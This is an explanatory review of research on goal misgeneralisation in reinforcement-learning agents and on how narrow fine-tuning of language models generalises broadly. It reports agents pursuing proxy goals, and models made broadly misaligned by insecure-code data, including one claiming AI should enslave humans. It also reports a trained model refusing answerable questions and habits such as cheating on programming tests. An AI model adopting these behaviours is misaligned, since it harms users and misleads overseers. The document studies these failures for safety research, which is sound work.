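In an unfamiliar situation, a reinforcement-learning agent can keep its skills but use them to pursue the wrong goal. Researchers call this failure goal misgeneralisation. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) gave the first experimental demonstrations of it. A small share of the training situations can determine whether it happens.

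### A coin that never moved

CoinRun is a video game in which an agent starts at the left of a level, gets past enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward for reaching a coin. A program generates the levels, so their layouts vary. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, then tested them on levels with the coin in a random place. The agents still avoided the obstacles and ran to the end, but they generally ignored the coin.

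Running to the end is a proxy goal, which earns reward in most training situations but is not the intended goal. It corresponds to a classifier's shortcut. The reward was correct, since the agents received it only for reaching the coin. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses this example to distinguish goal misgeneralisation from goal misspecification, where the goal people give a model does not fully match what they want.

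Langosco and colleagues then trained new agents with the coin placed randomly in some levels. When 2% of levels had a randomly placed coin, the agents ran past the coin far less often, and they did so even less often with larger shares. The usual training set had 100,000 levels, so 2% is about 2,000.

An agent that runs to the end of a level will sometimes touch the coin by accident. To estimate how often, the researchers made the coin invisible. Agents trained with the coin always at the end reached a visible coin more often than an invisible one, so they had not ignored it completely. Shah, Varma and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) and found that agents reached visible and invisible coins almost equally often. As a second remedy, they varied the coin's position slightly in every training level. Agents trained with coins spread over the last 20% of the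 level could find coins anywhere.

Slight variation in training is not always enough to teach an agent the intended goal. In another of Langosco and colleagues' environments, an agent searching a maze for cheese learned to go to the upper right corner, because the cheese was always there. When the researchers instead placed the cheese at random within a region around the corner, the agent still relied on location unless the region was quite large.

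### What the agents had learned instead

The CoinRun agents had an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which estimates how much reward will follow. Training uses the critic's estimates to improve the actor. The critic gave its highest estimates near the wall at the end of the level, and a coin's presence made no discernible difference to them. When Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable, the actor went through it and kept moving right all 114 times that it got there. An actor that had learned to seek out what the critic rated highly would have stopped at the wall. The actor had learned "move right" and the critic "reach the wall", although both had trained on the same levels. An agent might therefore pursue a proxy goal even if its critic had learned the right one.

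Sometimes the training data do not show which goal is intended. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. This is a failure only if the designers wanted the agent to seek lines rather than yellow things, and in training it could succeed by seeking either.

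According to Langosco and colleagues, an agent is most likely to learn a proxy goal instead of the intended one when the proxy is easier to learn. The proxy may depend on simpler features or offer more frequent signs of progress. In their Keys and Chests environment, an agent earned reward only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Training had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When there were twice as many keys as chests, the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest.

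An agent that fails by getting stuck or moving at random has lost its skills, which is a different problem from pursuing the wrong goal. To separate the two, Langosco and colleagues compare how probable the agent's path would be if it were pursuing some goal with how probable it would be if the agent were following fixed reactions to whatever is in front of it. If the path is more probable under the first explanation and the agent earns little reward, they call it goal misgeneralisation. They tried this on artificial paths in a small grid. Paths that led to the goal's old location had a 99.99% probability of being goal-directed, compared with 7% for paths that wandered at random unless they met a memorised route. The calculation quickly becomes infeasible in larger environments, and *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that the definition leaves "low reward" unspecified.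 Shah and colleagues add the condition that the agent must be capable of achieving the intended goal in the new situation.

### Informative moments that made too little difference

When the coin was always at the end, the CoinRun agents had no evidence against their proxy goal. Shah and colleagues describe an agent that had some evidence but still learned the wrong priorities. In their Monster Gridworld, an agent gains a point for each apple it collects and loses a point each time a monster catches it. It can also pick up shields, each of which destroys one monster on contact. Shields have no value of their own, so the best strategy is to collect them while monsters remain and then concentrate on apples.

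The researchers trained agents on episodes of 25, 100 or 200 steps and tested them all on episodes of 200. In the first 25 steps, monsters are almost always present, so an agent that always prefers shields does nearly as well as one that prefers them only when it needs them. Agents trained on 25-step episodes earned reward for eating some apples but never for collecting a shield, so the information that apples matter and shields don't was available to them. But after destroying all the monsters in the longer test episodes, they kept collecting shields at the expense of apples.

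Agents trained on 25-step episodes misgeneralised only partly. They collected more shields and fewer apples than agents trained on 200-step episodes, but fewer shields than an agent that always preferred shields would have. Agents trained on 100-step episodes, which included times without monsters, behaved almost identically to those trained on 200-step episodes. Training for longer on 25-step episodes would probably not have had the same effect as lengthening the episodes, because every agent trained for at least 3 billion steps, until its performance had stopped changing.

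An agent's own lack of skill can also make a situation rare. In another of Shah and colleagues' environments, an agent earns reward by cutting down trees, which grow back more slowly when few are left. At first the agent moved at random and rarely cut any, so trees were usually plentiful and any improvement in cutting earned more reward. The agent faced a shortage of trees only after it had become good enough at cutting to cause one. It then cut down nearly every tree and earned almost nothing for a long time before it learned to leave some standing. When the researchers set the minimum regrowth rate to zero, the trees never grew back and the agent earned no more reward.

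### Why a high average reward is not enough

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) work out how rare such informative situations can be before training may fail to rule out a proxy goal. An agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions, and its return is the total reward it collects, with later rewards counting slightly less. The researchers divide levels into two kinds:

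- A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is best for the proxy goal is also best for the intended goal.
- A level is distinguishing if some policy that is best for the proxy goal falls short of the best possible return on the intended goal by more than a chosen amount C.

When the coin is at the end of the level, running to the end is also the best way to get the coin, so the level is non-distinguishing. If the coin is halfway along and the agent can run past it, the level is distinguishing. Let α be the share of distinguishing levels in training and β their share once the agent is deployed. The dangerous case is when distinguishing levels are very rare in training (α close to 0) but make up nearly all levels in deployment (β close to 1).

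Ordinary reinforcement learning tries to maximise the average return over the training levels. In practice it stops at a policy whose average is within some margin ε of the best possible. The first theorem states that if returns lie between 0 and 1 and

α ≤ ε

then at least one policy is good enough to pass in training but pursues the proxy goal perfectly in deployment, where its average return is more than βC below the best possible.

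Suppose that 1% of training levels are distinguishing and that training stops with an average return within 0.02 of the best possible. A policy that pursues the proxy goal everywhere does as well as possible on the other 99% of levels. Even if it earns nothing on the distinguishing levels, where the maximum return is 1, its average falls by at most 0.01, which is within the margin. If 90% of deployment levels are distinguishing and C is 0.5, the same policy loses more than 0.45 on average in deployment.

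The loss from a proxy goal is the share of distinguishing levels multiplied by the loss on each one, much like the utility that determined which features fit into Huang and colleagues' narrow networks. A policy that loses only half the return on each distinguishing level could pass even if those levels made up 4% of the total, so raising α just above ε does not necessarily remove the danger.

The theorem shows only that training might produce such a policy. Policies that pursue the intended goal also pass, and which kind training produces depends on the learner's inductive bias, which the theorem does not cover.

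### Minimising the worst-case regret

Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose to train the agent on whichever levels it handles worst, measured by its regret. The regret of a policy π on a level θ is

regret(π, θ) = best possible return on θ − return of π on θ

In one maze, a mouse that reaches the cheese in 21 steps has a return of about 0.98. If the cheese is in the corner and the mouse goes straight there, its regret is zero. If the cheese is elsewhere and the mouse stays in the corner, its return is zero and its regret is about 0.98.

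In this training, a procedure called the adversary selects levels where the agent's regret is high, and the agent tries to reduce its regret. The aim, called minimax regret, is a policy whose regret on the worst selection of levels is as small as possible. By the second theorem, any policy within ε of this minimum is also within ε of the best possible return in deployment, regardless of α and β.

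If the agent can see which level it is in, a single policy could in principle act optimally on every level, so the smallest possible worst-case regret is zero. A policy within ε of that has an average regret of at most ε on any mixture of levels, including the deployment levels. With a margin of 0.02, the mouse that always goes to the corner no longer passes, because the adversary can make every level one where the mouse's regret is 0.98, however rarely such levels would have come up by chance.

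Training on the levels with the lowest return, instead of the highest regret, works poorly when some mazes are unsolvable. If walls cut the mouse off from the cheese, every policy has a return of zero, so an adversary that looks for low returns will choose these mazes even though the agent can learn nothing from them. Selecting for high regret excludes them, because the best possible return is also zero and so the regret is zero. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained agents on low-return levels, unsolvable mazes made up about 80% of the adversary's levels for most training mixtures, and the agents did badly even on ordinary levels.

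The guarantee becomes weaker when the agent cannot see everything that matters. Suppose one level has a reward behind one of two identical doors and the agent has time to open only one. The best it can do is guess, so it loses half the return on average. No policy can then have a worst-case regret below 0.5, so a policy with a regret of 0.4 on the cheese levels still counts as optimal. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that a refined objective that keeps reducing regret on the other levels could fix this.

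### Three mazes and three training methods

The theorems assume an adversary that can find the worst levels, or come close. To test methods that exist today, Abdel Sadek and colleagues built three maze environments, two modelled on Langosco and colleagues' mazes and the third on Keys and Chests. In each, a mouse moves through a 13-by-13 grid with randomly placed walls.

| Environment | Intended goal | Proxy goal | Non-distinguishing levels | Distinguishing levels |
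|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | reach the cheese | reach the top left corner | cheese in the corner | cheese anywhere |
| Cheese on a Dish | reach the cheese | reach the dish | cheese on the dish | cheese and dish placed separately |
| Keys and Chests | open chests | collect keys as well as open chests | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests |

The classification is approximate, especially for Keys and Chests, where the best order of collection depends on the layout. The researchers varied α from 0.001% to 10%, and also trained agents at 0% and 100%. They tested every agent on new distinguishing levels.

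They compared three training methods:

- Domain randomisation, the standard method, draws each batch of levels at random from the training distribution.
- Prioritised level replay keeps a store of 4,096 levels. It regularly draws new levels from the training distribution, estimates the agent's regret on them, and keeps those with the highest regret. In the version used here, the agent trains only on levels from the store.
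- ACCEL does the same but also makes altered copies of stored levels, for example by adding a wall or moving the mouse's starting point, and keeps the copies that have high regret. In the main experiments, these changes could not turn a non-distinguishing level into a distinguishing one.

Calculating regret requires the best possible return, which is not normally known during training, so the researchers used two versions of each regret-based method. One estimates the best possible return as the highest return the agent has achieved on that level. The other calculates it exactly with an algorithm that solves the maze. The exact version stands in for more accurate estimates than current methods can make in general.

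### How many distinguishing levels were enough

With domain randomisation, agents pursued the proxy goal in Cheese in the Corner and Keys and Chests until about 10% of the training levels were distinguishing. In Cheese on a Dish, about 1% was enough to prevent this. The agents that pursued the proxy goal had kept their skills, since they did well on ordinary levels and reached the corner or the dish on distinguishing ones.

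These shares can amount to many levels. A run of 200 million steps, with 256 mazes in each batch, covers roughly 1.6 million levels. At a share of 1%, about 16,000 of them are distinguishing, but this was not enough for domain randomisation in Cheese in the Corner. Langosco and colleagues' 2% in CoinRun came to about 2,000 separate levels, although agents could play each one many times. The different results show that neither 2% nor 10% is a general threshold.

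Regret-based training usually needed a smaller share of distinguishing levels. All the regret-based methods succeeded at 1% in Cheese in the Corner, and some succeeded at lower shares. ACCEL with exact regret did well in all three environments at every share above zero. At 1 in 100,000, an adversary would draw at most a few dozen distinguishing levels in a whole run of Cheese in the Corner, but ACCEL can keep them and fill its store with altered copies. Prioritised level replay with estimated regret was the weakest regret-based method overall, but unlike ACCEL, it does not need a way to alter levels.

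Abdel Sadek and colleagues also recorded which levels the adversaries selected. Distinguishing levels made up a larger share of the selection than of the training distribution, except in Keys and Chests with estimated regret. The larger share supports their explanation that the method works by giving the agent more practice on such levels. Unlike in the theorem's ideal case, the share still depended on α. The adversary seldom draws a distinguishing level when such levels are extremely rare, and every method except ACCEL with exact regret began to fail before α reached zero.

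Training for longer with domain randomisation can also give an agent more practice on distinguishing levels. In Cheese on a Dish with a share of 0.1%, agents gradually stopped pursuing the dish after 200 million steps. This fits the first theorem, since longer training should bring the policy closer to the best average return and so reduce ε. At lower shares, however, 1,500 million steps of domain randomisation were less effective than 200 million steps with most regret-based methods. Regret-based runs took about twice as long for the same number of training steps, because they also have to test levels that the agent does not train on.

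The threshold also depends on how easy the proxy goal is to learn. The mouse receives the maze as a set of grids, each showing where one kind of object is. In the main experiments, six identical grids showed the dish and only one showed the cheese, which gave the agent a slight bias towards the dish. With one grid for each, even domain randomisation was fairly robust at small shares. Adding dish grids made domain randomisation much more likely to fail but had little effect on the regret-based methods. The evidence against the proxy goal was the same in each case, so the change must come from the agent's inductive bias. Similarly, the number of counterexamples BERT needed depended on how hard the intended rule was to learn.

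An agent could score well on average on distinguishing levels and still fail to get the cheese in some positions. The researchers kept one maze and starting point fixed and moved the cheese through 122 positions. With better training methods and larger shares of distinguishing levels, agents generally reached the cheese in more positions, but some still failed at particular squares.

### When the regret estimate is wrong

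In Keys and Chests, ACCEL with estimated regret did worse than domain randomisation, probably because the estimate relies on the highest return the agent has achieved on a level, which can be far below the best possible return. Chests are scarce on the distinguishing levels, so an agent that focuses on collecting keys is unlikely to do well there by chance.

Suppose the best possible return on such a level is 2.9 and the agent usually gets 1.5, so its true regret is 1.4. If it has never got more than 1.6, the estimated regret is only 0.1, and the adversary discards the level as if the agent had already mastered it. On a level with many chests, a lucky attempt is more likely, so the estimated regret may be higher even if the agent has less to learn. These invented numbers illustrate the bias that Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose. ACCEL did well in the same environment when it used exact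 regret.

Biased estimates seem to have harmed ACCEL more than prioritised level replay because ACCEL can alter levels. This lets it multiply the few useful levels it finds when the estimates are accurate, but it multiplies the wrong ones when they are biased. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest training a second policy to find the highest possible return, or using a critic's predictions.

Regret-based training assumes that the reward is correct on the distinguishing levels, and if it is not, even an exact calculation of regret can mislead. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that reward functions may be wrong in these unusual cases. If a designer had tested a reward only on mazes with the cheese in the corner, a mistake in how it treats other mazes could go unnoticed. Under domain randomisation, a mistake that affects one level in a thousand would have little influence on the agent. Regret-based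 training could select those levels repeatedly, because the agent's behaviour looks bad under the mistaken reward, and so teach the agent the mistake. The experiments do not test this, since the reward was correct in all three mazes. Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose future work on training that treats the intended goal as uncertain in rare situations.

### When training has no distinguishing levels

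If α is zero, the reward does not favour the intended goal. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves a general version of this. Suppose two goals have the same optimal policies in every training situation, but in some new situation every optimal policy for the second goal is very bad for the first. If a training method guarantees only that the agent pursues the first goal skilfully in training, the agent may pursue the second goal in the new situation.

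If no training level distinguishes the intended goal from the proxy (α = 0), regret-based training can prevent goal misgeneralisation only when the adversary can create new levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested a version of ACCEL that could move the cheese anywhere or reverse the numbers of keys and chests. It filled its store with distinguishing levels and prevented goal misgeneralisation even at α = 0, with both exact and estimated regret. The designers did not have to identify the proxy goal, but they did have to let the right feature vary. That is easy in a maze where the cheese can be moved, but Shah and colleagues consider it a core difficulty in other settings, because so many features of the world stay fixed throughout training that nobody can anticipate which ones will matter.

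Shah and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that other researchers had built for another purpose. The agent had to visit coloured spheres in a particular order, and in training it sometimes had a partner that always visited them in the right order. It learned to follow the partner. When Shah and colleagues substituted a partner that always chose a wrong sphere, the agent still followed it and scored much worse than a random policy. The agent could observe the penalties, but it had never trained with a partner that made mistakes. Its developers suggested training it with a wider range of partners.

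Other approaches try to detect the proxy goal, or to change the agent's inductive bias, for instance by describing the goal to it in words. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) trains policies as decision trees, which people can read. In a grid where the goal was always in the top right corner and the lava never moved, the tree showed that the agent had not learned to look for the goal. Tests with the goal and the lava in new places confirmed this. But the agent got stuck in those tests, which looks more like a loss of skill than the pursuit of a different goal under Langosco and colleagues' definition. Reading the policy exposed the problem before the test, but large neural networks are not as easy to read.

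Most of these experiments train an agent once, on a single mixture of levels. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies agents trained in several stages with different goals, and tests whether the details of that training are enough to predict what an agent will do in an unfamiliar environment. It covers more than 100 training procedures, each tested on over 250 such environments. This range addresses a limitation that Shah and colleagues saw in their own examples, many of which they had designed to produce goal misgeneralisation. Those examples show that it can happen but give little evidence of how often it does.

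## How small fine-tuning sets change a language model far beyond their subject

Unlike the agents in the mazes, which learned their goals from scratch, a language model can already behave in many ways when fine-tuning begins. In pretraining it learned to continue the words of scientists, novelists, forum users and fictional villains, and later training, called post-training, made it answer as a helpful assistant. A few hundred more examples can hardly teach it a new way of behaving, but they may change which existing one it uses, and this can affect its answers on subjects the examples didn't cover.

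A model's pretraining affects what it learns from fine-tuning. *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026) compares versions of Pythia, a small open language model, that differed only in the random seed used in pretraining. The fine-tuning text stated single facts about invented people, cities and countries, and the test questions required the model to combine two of those facts. After the same fine-tuning, accuracy ranged from 21% to 32% across the versions with 160 million parameters, and from 30% to 54% across those with 410 million. When the researchers also trained the worst of the smaller versions to imitate a strong version's internal states, its accuracy rose from 22% to 40%.

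### Old names for birds

In *Weird Generalization* (December 2025), Betley, Cocola and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 with three passes through 208 examples. Each example paired a request to name a bird species with a name used in the nineteenth century but not today. Afterwards the model responded as if the current date were in the nineteenth century, even on subjects unrelated to birds. It cited the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention and gave the number of US states as 38, which was correct from 1876 to 1889.

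Other small datasets had similar effects. Betley and colleagues trained a model to use the German names of formerly German cities now in Poland or Czechia, and it behaved as if it were in the Germany of the 1920s to 1940s. Another model learned to name only Israeli foods when asked for a dish, and then gave partisan pro-Israel answers to political questions. Training had increased that model's internal activity related to Israel in general, but not to Israeli food. The researchers reproduced some of their results in several open models, so the effect is not specific to GPT-4.1.

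These datasets are small, but every example in them shows the unusual behaviour, whereas the 727 counterexamples in MNLI were mixed with hundreds of thousands of ordinary pairs. This fine-tuning includes no modern answers to counteract the unusual ones.

### Why a model learns more than the examples require

Suppose the model could end up following one of three rules. Under rule M, it stays a modern assistant. Under rule V, it answers everything like a Victorian. Under rule B, it answers like a Victorian when the subject is birds and like a modern assistant otherwise. Betley and colleagues explain the outcome with Bayes' rule. If D is the training data, then

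P(rule | D) ∝ P(D | rule) × P(rule)

The first factor on the right is the likelihood, which is how probable the training answers are under the rule. The second is the prior, which here stands for how readily the model adopts the rule before training on any of the examples.

The likelihood quickly excludes rule M. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a modern assistant gives an archaic bird name 1% of the time and a Victorian does so 90% of the time. Each archaic name then favours V over M by a factor of 90, and ten together favour it by a factor of about 3 × 10¹⁹. But rules V and B produce the same bird names, so the choice between them depends on the model's inductive bias, as it did with the red-pixel photos.

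Rule B should be easy to learn, since every training prompt asks for a bird species. Betley and colleagues suggest that the model still tends to learn rule V because B is more complex in a way that fine-tuning penalises. They cite work by Turner and colleagues (2025) on models fine-tuned with malicious medical advice. At the same training performance, models misaligned only about medicine needed larger weight changes than models misaligned about everything. Pretraining may be the reason, since it includes many texts by nineteenth-century writers and none by people who are Victorian only about birds, so the model probably represents the broad pattern better. The fine-tuning was also too light to add many new representations.

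This explanation came after the result, and Betley and colleagues say it does not provide a way to predict what effect a new dataset will have. But it could be tested by adding training examples that give modern answers to questions that are not about birds. These are counterexamples to rule V, so they should make B more likely.

### Insecure code and harmful answers

In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that contained a security vulnerability, without comment or explanation. As expected, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code in response to more than 80% of new requests. It also began to give harmful answers to harmless questions unrelated to code, for example claiming that AI should enslave humans. The researchers call this emergent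 misalignment.

The researchers measured misalignment with eight open-ended questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world. A second copy of GPT-4o scored each answer for harm and coherence, and the researchers discarded incoherent answers. The fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, compared with 0% for the original. The rate was about 50% for GPT-4.1, the most capable model in the comparison, and close to zero for weaker ones. The researchers selected the questions, so these figures compare the models but do not estimate how often they would give harmful answers in ordinary use.

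Several control datasets narrow down the cause.

| Fine-tuning data | Effect on unrelated questions |
|---|---|
| Insecure code in answer to ordinary requests | about 20% misaligned answers |
| Secure code in answer to the same requests | no similar misalignment |
| The same insecure code, but the user asks for it, for example for teaching | no similar misalignment |
| Answers that comply with harmful requests | no similar misalignment |
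| Number sequences from a model told to be evil | some misalignment |
| Number sequences from a model told to be helpful, or told nothing | none or almost none |

The third row is the most informative because the model trains on the same code and only the request differs. Insecure code alone is therefore not enough to cause the effect. Betley and colleagues propose that the effect depends on the assistant's apparent intention. On their account, it is malicious to secretly give a user unsafe code, but not to supply it for a class. This control is the basis of inoculation prompting, which adds such requests to training prompts.

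The fourth row shows that emergent misalignment is different from losing the ability to refuse. Models trained to comply with harmful requests complied but did not become malicious in general, while models trained on insecure code still refused most openly harmful requests.

The number sequences used for training contained no words, though numbers such as 666 and 911 appeared often. Misalignment was strongest when the researchers put the test questions in the same format as the training data. Asking for answers as Python code raised the rate of misaligned answers in every model trained on insecure code, including some that had seemed unaffected. A model can therefore pass a test in ordinary prose and still give misaligned answers in a format closer to its training data.

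Wang and colleagues (2025), cited by Betley and colleagues, mixed insecure with harmless code and found that the effect appeared only when at least 75% of the examples were insecure. In the same study, a little further training on harmless examples, even from another subject, greatly reduced the effect.

### Is it just the loss of safety training?

A simpler account is that any careless fine-tuning erodes the safe behaviour a model learned in post-training. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) argues for a version of this, in which training on insecure code degrades the internal structures that support a model's alignment.

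Betley and colleagues tested a base model, which has been pretrained but not post-trained and so has no safety training to lose. It gave misaligned answers far more often after fine-tuning on insecure code than after fine-tuning on secure code, so loss of safety training alone cannot explain the effect. The comparison is weakened by the fact that these base models answered every question with code. The researchers had to place their questions inside a programming task, where an insecure program and a malicious answer can be hard to tell apart. They therefore applied a stricter filter and checked by hand that most of the remaining answers were misaligned in other ways too.

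Erosion of safety training may still contribute in models that have had it. This explanation is harder to reconcile with the control in which users ask for the insecure code, since training on that code should erode safety training just as much.

### Which properties of the data predict spread

A dataset's topic is a poor guide to where its effects will appear. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, separated the topic of a prompt from the task, meaning what the model has to do with the topic. Combining three topics (medicine, finance and sport) with four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarising) gave them 12 datasets of 4,100 training prompts with harmful answers. They fine-tuned a model on each dataset and tested it on all 12 combinations.

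Misalignment spread more easily between topics than between tasks. A model trained to give bad medical tutoring also gave bad tutoring in finance and sport, but was less likely to produce harmful summaries. Misalignment spread strongly between advice and tutoring, possibly because both allow the model to tell the user directly what to do. It is easier to give a harmful answer that still makes sense to an open question about a risky investment than to a request to summarise a passage of mathematics. A language model rated prompts on how much they allowed such answers, without seeing any answers, and the prompts it rated higher tended to have higher rates of misaligned answers. Part of the difference between tasks may therefore reflect how easily misalignment can show in each task, rather than how far it has spread.

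Askin and colleagues checked the result in an artificial language where they could control how similar the topics and tasks were. Every task had two acceptable answers, one of which they arbitrarily called misaligned. They pretrained a small model, trained it to give the aligned answer everywhere, and then trained it to give the misaligned answer for one combination of topic and task. Similarity between tasks again mattered more than similarity between topics.

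In the same setting, a change spread further to other topics when the model had learned the task well before fine-tuning. This held across six tasks, and the effect was weaker but still present after adjusting for how well the fine-tuning had worked on its own topic. Askin and colleagues suggest that a model uses the same internal computation for every topic in a well-learned task, so a change made through one topic affects the others. For a poorly learned task, it may use separate computations. This fits the near-absence of emergent misalignment in weaker models, though weaker models differ from stronger ones in many other ways.

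The mix of answers in pretraining also affected the spread to other topics, but only on harder tasks. On the hardest, raising the misaligned answer's share from 32.5% to 100% increased the spread from about 7% to 15%. On the easiest, the spread stayed between 15% and 18%.

Fine-tuning a misaligned model on good answers from almost any one of the 12 combinations reduced its misalignment to nearly zero on a broad test, even when those answers did not match the data that had misaligned it. The models had earlier received extensive safety training, which may have made the helpful assistant easier to restore than misalignment was to induce.

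### Harmless data from a misaligned model

In subliminal learning, one model acquires another's traits from data that seem unrelated to them, whereas the examples in the bird and code experiments were visibly unusual. Askin and colleagues fine-tuned a "teacher" to be misaligned on one combination of topic and task, had it answer harmless prompts, and removed any answers that looked misaligned. They then trained a "student", a copy of the original model, on the remaining answers.

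Before training, one such student, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, gave misaligned answers 6.7% of the time. After training on its teachers' filtered answers to varied prompts, it did so 57.6% of the time, compared with 83.3% for the teachers. When the prompts were mathematics problems instead, the rate was 25.6%, although there were about six times as many problems as varied prompts.

Ordinary fine-tuning doesn't show whether the effect comes from the text or from the teacher, because the teacher writes the text. Askin and colleagues therefore used distillation, in which the student learns to match the probabilities that the teacher gives to each possible next token, so a different model can write the text. With a teacher misaligned on medical tutoring, students gave misaligned answers about 52% of the time, whether the text came from that teacher or from a model misaligned on summarising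 sport. When the sport model was the teacher and the medical model wrote the text, the rate was about 13%. The teacher determined the topics and tasks on which students were most misaligned, while the choice of text affected how much misalignment they acquired.

### When the original behaviour survives

A fine-tuning set can also consist entirely of things the model already does. Researchers have tested whether this changes what the model does elsewhere, using a method they call behaviour-compatible training. They choose two behaviours that look the same on the training prompts and differ on the test prompts. For example, every training prompt asks for an answer in English and in capitals, and the test prompts ask for Spanish. The answers to the test prompts show whether the model still follows instructions, as it did originally, or has learned to write English in capitals whatever the prompt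 says.

Most of these experiments used a production model from the Qwen family with 235 billion parameters. In the example, the model lost its original behaviour and answered in English when the prompt asked for Spanish. After training on correct answers to arithmetic problems, it also answered correctly when told to make a mistake. To rule out models that had simply broken down, the researchers counted a change of behaviour only if the model kept at least 90% of its original score on a general knowledge test. They later added tests of reasoning and instruction-following.

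Some small differences in the prompts reversed the result. A model trained to follow a tag that was always "English" later ignored the tag "Spanish", but when the two languages were swapped, the model still followed the tag. A model trained to mention elephants still mentioned cats when asked to, while one trained to mention plants did not switch to animals. The researchers did not choose their settings at random, so the experiments can't be used to estimate how often models keep following instructions after such training.

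The original behaviour was most fragile when each prompt described a two-position switch that was always in the same position during training. It survived more often when training varied the relevant part of the prompt. When the language tag in training could say English, French or German, the model had to use the tag, and it then also answered in Spanish when the tag said Spanish. But when the three options were English, British English and Scottish English, it answered Spanish tags in English. As with Qin and colleagues' copied sentences, nominal variety was not enough to preserve the general rule.

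Training on answers from another model overturned the original behaviour more often than reinforcement learning or training on the model's own answers did. Diluting the data until 90% consisted of ordinary instruction-following examples made little difference. The added examples didn't necessarily contradict the new rule, because an ordinary request in English doesn't show the model what to do with a Spanish tag. This may explain the apparent conflict with the 75% threshold for insecure code.

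Reinforcement learning can make a model worse on questions it is able to answer. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) used two sets of multiple-choice questions that were identical except for a label at the start. They first prepared the model to mix two policies, each of which answered questions with one label and refused those with the other. Reinforcement learning on questions with the first label then led the model to almost always use the policy that answered them. Accuracy on those questions rose from 40% to 63%, while accuracy on questions with the second label fell from 40% to zero because the model refused to answer.

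In another version, the tasks had dates. Training on tasks from 2025 improved the model's performance on those tasks, but it still underperformed on tasks from 2026 and 2027. Further training on 2026 tasks did not help with 2027. Barzdukas and colleagues caution that failures in real models may not resemble these. The experiments show that training can select among policies tied to a context, but they do not show how often ordinary models contain such policies.

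### Does training select a character?

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose that a language model learns to simulate many characters in pretraining, and that post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. Each further training example counts as evidence about what the Assistant is like. Someone who slips vulnerabilities into code is more likely than other people to be malicious, and someone who uses archaic bird names is more likely to live in the nineteenth century, so the model's other answers shift to fit such a character. Someone who writes insecure code on request is just doing what was asked, which explains why misalignment did not spread in the control where the insecure code was requested.

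Persona selection identifies possible broad rules, and the preference for simple rules explains why the model doesn't restrict the new character to one subject. The two explanations make different predictions in some cases. If the preference for simple rules causes the spread, an arbitrary habit unconnected to any kind of person can spread too, as long as ignoring the context is simpler than checking it. The language tags fit this explanation better than a change of character, since people who write in English when asked don't typically refuse to write Spanish. Persona selection predicts more specifically that traits should change together if they go together in the people and characters of the training text.

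Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, tested whether traits change together in this way. They raised each of 24 traits, such as cooperativeness, spitefulness and power-seeking, in three models and measured how the other 23 changed. They used only 50 examples per trait for fine-tuning, and compared fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, instructions in the prompt, and examples in the prompt.

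Fine-tuning typically moved other traits about a quarter as much as the intended one, so some spread is normal. Correlations between traits in people predicted these effects only weakly, with a rank correlation of about 0.32 (1 would mean a perfect match in order, 0 no relation). Some effects were the opposite of what human psychology would suggest. For example, training a model to be cooperative made it less caring towards users and more compliant with harmful requests.

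The training method also mattered. The effects of fine-tuning one model correlated at 0.71 with the effects of fine-tuning the other models, but at only 0.42 with the effects of reinforcement learning. If training only selected a character, making a model more cooperative should change its other traits in the same way whichever method was used. Hunter and colleagues conclude that this challenges the strong form of persona selection. Marks and colleagues do not insist on the strong form, and say they are unsure how complete their account is. Hunter and colleagues ran each combination of trait, method and model only once, so individual surprising results are weaker evidence than the overall pattern.

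### Why some habits stay in their context

Persona selection as stated does more to explain why the effects of training spread to other contexts than why they sometimes stay in one. For example, a company can sometimes train a model to be playful under one prompt without making it playful everywhere. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) suggests that a model has a default persona that influences its behaviour in every context, along with local personas for particular contexts. The effects of training should then spread if it changes the default persona, but not if it changes a local one.

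Researchers fine-tuned 120 models, using two base models, four behaviours (one was mentioning goblins) and 15 system prompts, which are standing instructions placed before the user's message. They measured the narrowness of each trained behaviour by subtracting its average rate under other prompts from its rate under the training prompt. If a model mentioned goblins in 90% of answers under its training prompt and an average of 20% under others, the narrowness would be 70 points. Before fine-tuning, they had measured how far each prompt moved the model's internal state from its state under the default prompt. The greater this distance, the narrower the trained behaviour tended to be, with an average correlation of 0.72 for one base model and 0.59 for the other.

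The distance between a model's internal states under two prompts may reflect any difference between the prompts, not only a difference in character, so the correlation alone doesn't show that personas are responsible. Zhao and colleagues therefore changed the distance directly. They trained a model under a playful prompt to respond to ordinary web text as it would under the default prompt, which brought the two internal states closer together. They then taught it a new behaviour under the playful prompt. The narrowness of flattery fell from 26 points to 6, and that of cheating on programming tests from 18.5 to about zero, but that of the goblin habit fell only from 62 to 51. The distance therefore seems to affect how far a habit spreads, but much more for some habits than for others.

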